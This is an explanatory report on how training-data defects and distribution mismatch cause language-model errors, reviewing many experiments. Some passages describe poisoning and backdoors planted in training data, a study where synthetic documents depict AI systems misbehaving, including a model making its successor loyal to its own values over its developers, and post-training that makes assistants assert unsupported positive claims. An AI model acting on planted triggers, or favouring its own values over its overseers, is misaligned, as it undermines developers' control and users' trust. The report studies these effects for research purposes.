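# Training-data defects and runtime distribution mismatch in language models

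## What a data defect and a runtime mismatch are

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or half a document, it produces text that its training has made likely to follow. Two sources of error involve the text the model learned from. A data defect is a fault in that text, which may be out of date, biased, full of repeats or tampered with. A runtime mismatch occurs when the model is given a task unlike anything in that text, even if the text is sound. The two are easy to confuse because the user sees a fluent wrong answer in both cases.

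### From corpus to answer

The definition in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) is short: a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words or pieces of words into which software cuts text. The probability of a whole text follows from the probability of each token given the tokens before it:

log D(t₁ … tₘ) = log D(t₁) + log D(t₂ | t₁) + … + log D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

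A program that can assign a probability to every possible next token can also assign a probability to any text and generate text.

Training sets those numbers. The training corpus is all the text that developers train a model on, from the first stage to the last. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers filter out harmful material, delete duplicates and try to even out the coverage of topics before training starts.

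In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text token by token. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the usual objective as a penalty that training drives down:

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of the training text and p̂ is the model's. The penalty is high when the model gives a low probability to text that the corpus contains. Suppose a corpus completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" nine times in ten and with "Sydney" once. A model that gives the two cities 90% and 10% has an average penalty of 0.33. A model that gives them 99% and 1% is more accurate about Australia, but its penalty is 0.47. Pretraining therefore favours the model that matches the corpus, including its mistakes.

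For a sense of scale, *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, pretrained four of its six open models on the same 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion of the tokens were synthetic, meaning generated by software. A further 1.9 trillion or so, chosen more carefully, went into what the paper calls mid-training, which counts as pretraining here because its objective is still next-token prediction.

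In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model on examples of good answers and also let it attempt tasks, rewarding the attempts that succeed. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team trained separate copies on five kinds of work, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning, then merged the copies into one model and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors that models copy from their corpus, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so a falsehood in the pretraining text does not always reach the user. The learned distribution is the set of probabilities that the model, after post-training, gives to texts and to continuations of a prompt.

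At runtime, after training is over, the software splits the prompt into tokens. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. The model uses only its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted, and the text so far, without looking anything up in its training corpus. The text can include more than what the user typed. Many systems use retrieval, which fetches documents at runtime and adds them to the prompt, and reasoning models write out intermediate steps that influence later tokens.

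### The two kinds of fault

A training-data defect is a fault in the training corpus that exists regardless of what anyone later asks the model. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a corpus that keeps repeating the false claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, when he improved on earlier designs. A model trained on that corpus learns the error and names Edison when asked who invented the light bulb. Someone could find the error by reading the corpus, without running a model.

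A runtime distribution mismatch is a difference between the tasks and prompts a model receives in use and those it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training text, and that certain models may answer it incorrectly. This can happen even if every sentence in the corpus is true. When the K2-Horizon team tested the merged model, the remaining weak spots included unfamiliar formats of agent harness, the software through which a model calls tools and gets their results back. The team aimed its last round of demonstrations at such gaps.

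A runtime mismatch is a relation between the training corpus and the prompts, so nobody can find one by reading the corpus alone. Prompts that resemble the training text are in-distribution and those that do not are out-of-distribution, but this is a matter of degree. Almost any long prompt is new word for word, and models handle most of them well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that systems tend to do worse in languages that are less common in their training data. Between English and a language with a few thousand written pages, there is no point at which prompts suddenly become out-of-distribution.

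This report deals mainly with four data defects. A corpus is stale if it states as current something that has since changed, or if it ends before the change. It is socially biased if it links a group of people to a trait, job or place more strongly than the facts warrant, or covers some groups far more than others. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model summarises a news item about a "Dr. Kim" and adds that Kim is from South Korea, though the item names no country.

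Duplication means that the same or nearly the same text appears many times in the corpus. Each copy counts separately in the pretraining loss, so a page that appears a thousand times has a thousand times the weight of a page that appears once, whether or not the page is true. Poisoning means that someone deliberately places text in the corpus to change how the model behaves. It differs from ordinary error because it is intentional, and from a hostile prompt because it changes the training data rather than the input to a trained model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists manipulation of training data and hostile inputs as separate attacks in its March 2025 report, according to the National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*.

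### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians worked out a vocabulary for mismatch before there were chatbots. Let x be the input, here a prompt, and y the right output. P(x) describes which prompts occur, P(y) how often each output is the right one, and P(y|x) which output is right for a given prompt. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, sets out:

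P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Each named type of shift is a change in one of these factors.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a hospital gives ward notes full of abbreviations to a model trained mostly on ordinary prose. The abbreviations mean what they always did, but the model has seen few of them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) mentions unknown medical abbreviations and code or XML in the input as difficulties of this kind.

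In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a model that sorts customers' messages into complaints and praise might be trained when 10% of messages are complaints. A faulty product then raises that share to 60%, but the wording typical of complaints and of praise doesn't change. If the word "finally" occurs in 30% of complaints and 10% of messages of praise, the probability that a message containing it is a complaint rises from 25%, or 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09), to about 82%, or 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04). A model that still relies on the old proportions will mistake many complaints for praise.

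Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now calls for a different output. Tamang and colleagues describe a negative word that becomes slang for something good, so a review that once counted as negative is now positive. Concept shift can also come from a change in the world rather than in the language. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of reliability problems, uses the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami.

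These boundaries are less firm than the notation suggests. The knowledge-tracing study counts a change in P(y|x) as concept shift only if P(x) stays the same, whereas Tamang and colleagues count any change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes. Under the wider definition, the complaints example is also concept shift, because the probability attached to "finally" rose from 25% to 82%. Tamang and colleagues leave label shift out of their scheme, and they acknowledge that covariate and concept shift often occur together in practice.

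The symbols also don't determine who or what is to blame. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* treats the Messi question as a distribution shift, while Huang and colleagues class outdated knowledge as a data fault. Both descriptions fit because the sentence in the corpus was true when someone wrote it, but the right answer has since changed and the corpus has nothing later.

### Sorting causes by stage

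Researchers more commonly classify causes by the stage at which they enter. Huang and colleagues, writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, divided the causes of hallucination into data, training and inference (running the finished model). They used "hallucination" to mean plausible output that is false or departs from what the user supplied.

Their data causes are misinformation and social bias, the limits of what a corpus covers (recent events, rare specialist facts, copyrighted books), and poor post-training examples. Their training causes include fine-tuning that forces the model to answer every question, and feedback from human raters who prefer agreement to truth. Their inference causes are the random choice of tokens, too little attention to the prompt as an answer grows longer, a mathematical limit in the model's last layer, and failures of reasoning.

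Runtime mismatch has no heading of its own in this scheme, but examples of it appear under all three. Data covers questions in medicine or law, which general text covers thinly. Training covers "exposure bias", which arises because the model predicts each token from genuine text in pretraining but continues from its own output, including its errors, at runtime. Under inference, Huang and colleagues place the "reversal curse", in which a model that can answer when a fact has the form "A is B" fails when the question runs from B to A. A scheme that assigns every cause to one stage has no obvious place for a mismatch, because a mismatch is a difference between the corpus and the prompt.

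Later writers have adjusted the division without replacing it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes an alternative by the researcher Cossio that gives the prompt its own category, alongside data and model. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) keep data, training and inference for their review of 30 papers but allow the categories to overlap. They warn that biased or incomplete data may combine with unstable choice of tokens at runtime to compound the errors.

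### When both faults are present

A two-by-two comparison can measure such combinations. Two otherwise identical models train on the same corpus, except that one model's copy is clean and the other's has a defect. Both answer the same questions, once in a familiar form and once in an unfamiliar one. The error rates in this table are invented.

| | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
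| Clean corpus | 4% | 15% |
| Defective corpus | 8% | 35% |

The defect alone adds 4 percentage points (8 − 4), and the mismatch alone adds 11 (15 − 4). The last cell is 35%, which is 16 points above the 19% (4 + 4 + 11) we would see if the two effects were additive. Those 16 points arise only when both faults are present. Neither fault causes the 4% in the first cell, since a model can err on a familiar prompt even after training on clean text.

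A joint part could arise when a few pages in the corpus give the wrong dose for a medicine and many give the right one. A question in standard wording resembles the correct pages, but the same question in ward shorthand happens to resemble the incorrect ones, so the model gives the wrong dose. Either deleting the bad pages or writing the question out in full would have prevented the error. A backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, is the extreme case, with practically its whole effect in the joint part.

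Epidemiologists have dealt with this kind of table for decades. Their stock example is lung cancer in people who both smoke and work with asbestos. The combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones, and *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* notes that reducing either exposure also reduces the risk attributed to the other. The size of the excess depends on the scale. Measured in ratios, the invented defect doubles the error rate (from 4% to 8%) and the mismatch multiplies it by 3.75, which together predict 30%. That leaves an excess of 5 points, compared with 16 when the effects are added. Points are the better unit for estimating how many wrong answers a repair would prevent. But an excess on either scale describes only rates. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for authors of medical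 studies, cautions that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism, and the same is true of the mechanism inside a language model.

The model makes 35 errors in every hundred unfamiliar prompts. Cleaning the corpus reduces this to 15, so the defect seems to account for 20 of the errors, or 57%. Putting the questions in familiar form instead reduces it to 8, so the mismatch seems to account for 27, or 77%. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 134%, so they can't be treated as separate shares of the blame.

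The excess comes from counting some errors twice. If neither repair ever spoils a right answer, four of the 35 original errors remain after both repairs, so the repairs can remove 31 between them. Cleaning alone removes 20 and rewording alone removes 27, so at least 20 + 27 − 31 = 16 errors are ones that either repair would remove by itself. Each of those 16 occurred only because the bad text and the unfamiliar prompt were both present. Splitting the 16 evenly would attribute 12 errors to the data and 19 to the mismatch, but this accounting convention doesn't predict the effect of either repair, since cleaning the corpus still removes 20 errors, not 12.

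## The view that faults come from the training data

On one view, most of a language model's faults come from its training corpus, and developers should fix them there. The argument is that changing only the corpus changes the model's behaviour. Researchers show this through controlled retraining, in which they train two models on corpora that differ in one property and compare them. Comparing different companies' finished models would be much weaker evidence, since those models also differ in size, design and length of training.

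### Changing one thing at a time

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on altered versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. C4 comes from a web crawl, and the Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, code and medical papers. For each test, every model got the same fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and the same questions, so any systematic difference in scores came from pretraining.

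To measure the effect of the data's age, the team trained models on versions of C4 built from pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, tweets and scientific text sorted by year. Each year between the pretraining text and the test text lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for each year's gap in the fine-tuning data. The 2022 model did worse than older ones on material from the Obama years. Fine-tuning on text from the same year as the test did not remove the loss caused by the pretraining gap. The average effect was close to zero in models with 20 million parameters, which suggests that small models don't pick up such differences.

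Other models were trained after a quality or toxicity filter had removed part of the corpus. The quality filter used a classifier that favors text resembling Wikipedia and books, and the toxicity filter used one that looks for profanity, insults and threats. Each model in the last group was trained with one source removed. The table shows some of the effects on question answering, relative to a model trained on the full corpus.

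| Text removed | Share of corpus left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-quality pages of C4 | 91% | +2.5% |
| Highest-quality pages of C4 | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic pages of C4 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic pages of C4 | 92% | +1.7% |
| Web crawl in the Pile | 73% | −4.8% |
| Books in the Pile | 93% | −2.7% |
| Academic papers in the Pile | 87% | +0.2% |

Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering improved performance on average, but it worsened answers about books and made the models more likely to write toxic text. Toxicity filtering made them less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it, which is a drawback for forum moderation. They conclude that fine-tuning can reduce the effects of these choices but not eliminate them.

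The smallest differences in the table could be due to chance, because the team could not afford to repeat its runs. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, with three random starting points for each combination. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between otherwise identical runs was as high as 2 points for some corpora on most tasks. Chance is less likely to explain the effect of removing the web crawl, although removing it also left the model with 27% less text.

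### Experiments with larger models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models lacked knowledge of the subject, performed as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tests, and resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject.

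In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used the unfiltered model from that project as a baseline and varied only what the corpus contained about AI. They trained one new model on a corpus with almost all text about AI removed. For two others, they kept that text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

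The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two options each. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. The team wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503. These are the shares of misaligned choices, meaning choices against what the developers intended, before any post-training:

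| Corpus | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text had taught it to misbehave. The good examples had a much clearer effect. They lowered the score by 36 points, far more than the variation Magnusson and colleagues found between runs, and the drop carried over to scenarios for which the corpus had no matching documents.

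The effect also survived identical post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. However, the model trained with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training, so an effect seen in pretraining may later reverse. Choosing between two written options is also weak evidence of what a model would do over a long task with real tools, and these models were too weak to attempt such tasks.

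### How a model copies a falsehood

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has a high probability in the training text. The paper contrasted these answers with errors caused by poor learning, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A larger model should get better at multiplication, but it should also produce more imitative falsehoods because it matches the training text more closely.

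TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it will shatter, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

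Lin and colleagues kept 437 of the questions only after checking that GPT-3 did not reliably answer them correctly, so awkward wording could have caused the low scores. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better, as they usually do. They also paraphrased the original questions, and the scores barely moved. These results make wording an unlikely explanation, but they are still indirect evidence that the faults come from the training data, because Lin and colleagues looked at patterns in the answers and did not count false statements in the corpus.

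Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* by planting falsehoods in training data. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with and without a small set of examples containing a false substitution, such as Korea for Canada. The planted error appeared in 78% to 87% of test answers from the contaminated models and in none from the clean ones. They also built a method for tracing a bad answer back to the training examples behind it. In tests with harmful and backdoor examples, at least 96% of the 250 training examples it ranked highest were planted, while none of the older methods in the comparison reached 30%. If such tracing also works on a full pretraining corpus, which is vastly larger, developers could find the text to correct without reading everything.

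TruthfulQA's results are now out of date. TruthfulQA predicted that fine-tuning would help more than increasing model size, because fine-tuning can reward something other than imitation, and Kalai and colleagues report that post-training does reduce common misconceptions. But post-training can also add errors. One widespread method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people prefer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that this training raised the rate at which an assistant made positive claims from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative.

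Falsehoods can also enter training through the model's own writing. When developers reward a model for a correct final answer, they also reinforce the reasoning that came before it. According to *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), invented facts appeared in 25% to 55% of reasoning sentences, and the models became more likely to repeat them. The models memorised an invented fact just as strongly even when they retracted it later in the same reasoning.

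Defenders of the data view can fairly point out that a model's attempts are training text too. But nobody could have found these falsehoods by inspecting the corpus before training began, so developers have to fix them by changing what they reward or which attempts the model learns from.

### Rare facts

A corpus can also fail by containing too little about a subject. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. As the count went from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55%.

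The count is rough, since in a hand-checked sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. People given the necessary background text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions are not harder in themselves.

To test whether the relationship was causal, the team took 100 questions from each range of document counts, removed every matching document from C4 and retrained a model of 4.8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had matched many documents. It hardly changed on questions that had matched few, because the original model had also done badly on those. The experiment shows that removing relevant documents lowers accuracy, but not how much adding a few would help a model learn a rare fact.

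*Under the Influence* (2026) found a much smaller effect in a similar experiment. Removing the supporting text lowered accuracy on well-covered facts by 3.7 points with one corpus and 3.2 with Wikipedia. However, these models had learned few facts in the first place, and the measurement was noisy. With the first corpus, 601 facts had enough supporting text to count. The filtered model missed 52 that the full model got right, but the net loss of 3.7 points is only about 22 facts, so the filtered model must have got about 30 right that the full model missed. Removing a fact's supporting text can't teach a model that fact, and the paper attributes such gains to interference between answer options in its multiple-choice test.

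A model's failure on a thinly covered fact could be blamed on a defect in the corpus or on the rarity of the question. Kandpal and colleagues treated such facts as ones the model had failed to learn, and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that diagnosis for recent models.

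The researchers tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. First they showed the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually completed the passage correctly or answered a direct question placed after it. Then they asked four ordinary questions without the passage, using two wordings in each of two directions (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at that venue). To pass this second test, the model had to get all four mostly right.

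GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro had stored facts from rarely visited pages nearly as often as facts from frequently visited ones (94.5% against 99.5%), but it recalled those it had stored much less often (63.3% against 84.6%). When such models could write out intermediate steps first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

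When these models give a wrong answer about an obscure Wikipedia fact, it is usually because the request was unlike the passage that contained the fact in training, not because the corpus lacked it. Small models are different. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the same facts. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, since developers tend to include all of it in the training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a wider survey, still describes failures on rare, specialist and cultural knowledge as persistent despite larger models.

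Thin coverage of a single fact does not seem to be a defect in itself. Ten accurate pages about a village contain no fault, and the shortage matters only when someone asks about the village. More pages might correct a model's wrong answer, but so might a better prompt, and the fact that one repair works doesn't prove that there was a single cause. A fact missing from the data entirely is a clearer gap, and so is far thinner coverage of whole groups of people than of others.

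### What the view predicts

If a false statement in the corpus causes an error, the error should recur however the user words the question, and it should disappear when developers correct the text and retrain the model. The paraphrases in TruthfulQA support the first prediction. The clean models in Li and colleagues' experiment support the second, at least for fine-tuning data, because the planted error never appeared without the planted text.

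An error that survives rewording fits the first prediction, but it doesn't prove that the corpus contains bad text. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions close to the original wording and natural rephrasings, and found no significant effect. So when a model has stored a fact but can't retrieve it, it also tends to get that fact wrong under both wordings.

The second prediction is stronger but takes more computing to test. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. Smaller trials can help. Magnusson and colleagues found that trials with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. That accuracy is good enough for choosing between general data recipes, but perhaps not for checking whether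 one false claim is gone.

### Can a corpus cover every use?

The main objection is that correcting a corpus never covers every use, because people will ask for things its builders didn't anticipate. Collecting more data may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora built by different teams and found that largely the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. Another large crawl of the web would therefore mostly repeat the gaps of the last one. The corpus also doesn't determine everything that happens at runtime. O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of their models' training data, but the models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

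Defenders reply that training text can help with a use it doesn't match. Longpre and colleagues found that general web text helped more with academic questions than academic papers did. Performance on those questions rose by 2.2% when they removed academic papers from the Pile, but fell by 5.9% when they removed the general web crawl. The held-back scenarios that Tice and colleagues used are another example, though they shared the format of the rest. The reply is convincing for new questions on broadly familiar subjects, but weaker for a new kind of task, which none of these experiments set out to test.

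Filtering also looks less attractive because it removes variety along with low-quality text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a raw sample of web text with five filtered versions. Filtering worked better for small models and short training. But models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw sample than on any filtered version once they had trained on the text enough times. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped. The researchers estimate that leaving a full 240-trillion-token web crawl unfiltered may become the best choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By their formula, that is roughly 700 times the compute needed to train a 1-trillion-parameter model on the crawl once.

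Below such budgets, selecting data can still improve results. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) trained an existing model further on selected educational and scientific text. The model scored 36.3 using a fifth of the computation needed for training on the full corpus, which reached a peak score of 34.5. Selection gave no advantage in a model of 1.1 billion parameters, which scored 14.1 with the selected text and 14.6 with the full corpus.

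A corpus can also be repaired without removing text. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples helped much more than deleting text about AI, and *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes leaving some falsehoods in the fine-tuning data, labelled as false and paired with corrections.

Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, not whether its answers are true. They acknowledge that false text resembling good text could do harm, though they did not find much of it in their web data. Their result is a reason to keep messy pages, but it has little bearing on whether to correct false ones. A page with its words scrambled may still put "Australia" near "Canberra", whereas a well-written page that gives the capital as Sydney trains the model on a false claim.

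## The view that failures come from unfamiliar tasks

On the opposing view, a model can learn from entirely correct text and still fail, because it is reliable only on tasks, prompts and answers close to those it learned from. Supporters of this view test one model on two versions of a task that are equally difficult but not equally common in training text, whereas controlled retraining changes the corpus and keeps the questions the same. If the model does much better on the common version, false text in the corpus is unlikely to explain the difference.

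### The cipher experiment

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model pretrained to predict the next word of internet text would be more accurate when the task is common in that text, when the right answer is probable and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable. They predicted this even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability should not matter.

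The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The same procedure decodes all 25 shifts, but three of them are much more common online than the others. People on internet forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the cipher.

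The researchers gave GPT-4, a leading model at the time, 100 ordinary news sentences in each cipher, along with the size of the shift and a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It managed less than 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. Anyone who can count back one letter or three can count back two, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. GPT-4 showed similar gaps on other tasks:

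| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Make an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Calculate a formula | 9/5 × x + 32: 33% | 7/5 × x + 31: 0% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no particular use. Sorting provided another check. In the web corpus C4, mentions of alphabetical order outnumber mentions of reverse alphabetical order by about 150 to 1, while mentions of ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%).

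Accuracy did not follow frequency exactly. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. C4 was only a stand-in for GPT-4's own training corpus, which may have had a different mix of forum posts and pages explaining ciphers.

To test the effect of the answer's probability, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13, replaced some words in the sentences with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% on the original sentences and 13% on the shuffled ones. When it made an error, it often produced a more likely sentence than the correct one. For example, it decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users".

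Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect such errors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded text fits a possible decoding, and the second measures how common that decoding is as text. Only one decoding truly fits, but a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly also gives some weight to wrong ones, so the second factor can change the answer. Suppose the coded text fits the right sentence nine times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 20 times as common. The wrong sentence then has the larger product, by a ratio of 20 to 9. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave in much the same way, not that it literally does this calculation.

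The input's probability had a weaker effect. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of the likely sentences in the cipher and 11% of the unlikely ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between the two.

McCoy and colleagues prompted models to answer immediately in these experiments, although they knew that step-by-step prompting could raise accuracy considerably. They were comparing conditions, and claimed that rare tasks are harder for a model, not impossible.

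### What reasoning models changed

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. The model made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

A gap between common and rare versions of a task reappeared when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1-preview sorted the list better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded ordinary sentences in shift ciphers about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12, but did worse with the rarer shift of 12 when the sentences were unlikely.

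The answer's probability still had a large effect. On the cipher task, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The model also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. For acronyms and ciphers, it used far more tokens on the rare version of the task than on the common one, even where accuracy was nearly identical.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the effect persists because the model still writes its reasoning by predicting text, and because it may favour reasoning that ends in a plausible answer. They propose letting models run code, which would treat every shift alike.

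A better prompt can also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for generating task instructions that improved cipher decoding most for the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. The results were uneven, and with a shift of 10 the method helped Llama 3.1 405B but made GPT-4o worse. A prompt doesn't change the training data or the model's weights, so where the method helped, the model already had an ability that the earlier prompt hadn't brought out.

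### A bound on the damage

Reasoning models do better on unfamiliar tasks partly because they write out steps, known as a chain of thought. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that this reasoning itself works only near the training data. They express the idea as a bound:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the model's expected loss, or penalty for errors, on the tasks it performs in use. R_train is the model's average loss on n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss on one example. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

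The distance term, Δ, is the total variation distance between the training and use distributions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of examples, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose 90% of prompts are in English and 10% in Welsh during training, the split is 60% to 40% in use, and the distribution of prompts within each language stays the same. Then Δ is 0.3, and the middle term allows the loss to rise by as much as 0.6B.

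The proof splits the gap between test loss and measured training loss into two parts. The part caused by the change of distribution is at most 2BΔ. The last term bounds the part that comes from having only n examples, using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of random draws strays from its true mean.

The bound gives the view only limited support. It caps the loss, so a large distance allows failure but doesn't predict it. Once Δ reaches one half, the middle term alone equals B, the worst possible loss, so the bound no longer restricts the loss. The last term is valid only for a model chosen before the training sample is drawn. A model fitted to the sample needs a larger term to account for how many different rules it could have learned. The case for the view therefore depends on the experiments.

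### New combinations of familiar steps

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on short strings of letters, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. They mainly used two operations. One shifts every letter by 13 places in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn APPL into NCCY and then CCYN. Each training example gave the task, the intermediate string and the final answer.

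Two operations can form four pairs, counting order and repeats. On pairs from training, the models got the whole response exactly right 100% of the time. Models trained on three pairs and tested on the fourth did so 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0% when the test included an operation absent from training, which is less surprising, since nothing in training could have taught the models what that operation's symbol meant.

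On the fourth pair, the models always wrote the correct intermediate string and then almost always gave the wrong answer. Suppose the pair missing from training moves the first letter twice. In the three training pairs, a first step that moved a letter was always followed by a 13-place shift, so the rule "after moving a letter, shift by 13" fitted the training data as well as "do what the instruction names". Zhao and colleagues found that the models did copy the most similar familiar pair.

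Even the 0.01% was a coincidence. For a string such as ANAN, both operations give NANA, so the wrong one produces the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, about 0.006%, have this property.

In another test, models trained to apply the two operations in one order had to apply them in the reverse order. They always gave the right final answer but never the right intermediate string. The order doesn't affect the result, so the models could repeat the familiar sequence and still answer correctly. Anyone checking only the answers would have concluded that the models followed the instructions.

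Models trained on four-letter strings also got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four.

The models quickly learned to handle the new combination when examples of it made up only 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. This repair worked by making the task familiar. Supporters of the data view could point out that it also changed the training corpus, but the original examples contained no error to correct.

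A developer can add such examples only for tasks that someone has thought of. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* that more data alone can't solve the problem for tasks that need longer solutions than any in training, because there is always a task that needs a longer one. They distinguish solution length from input length. A short logic puzzle may take many more steps to solve than a page of repeated letters takes to process.

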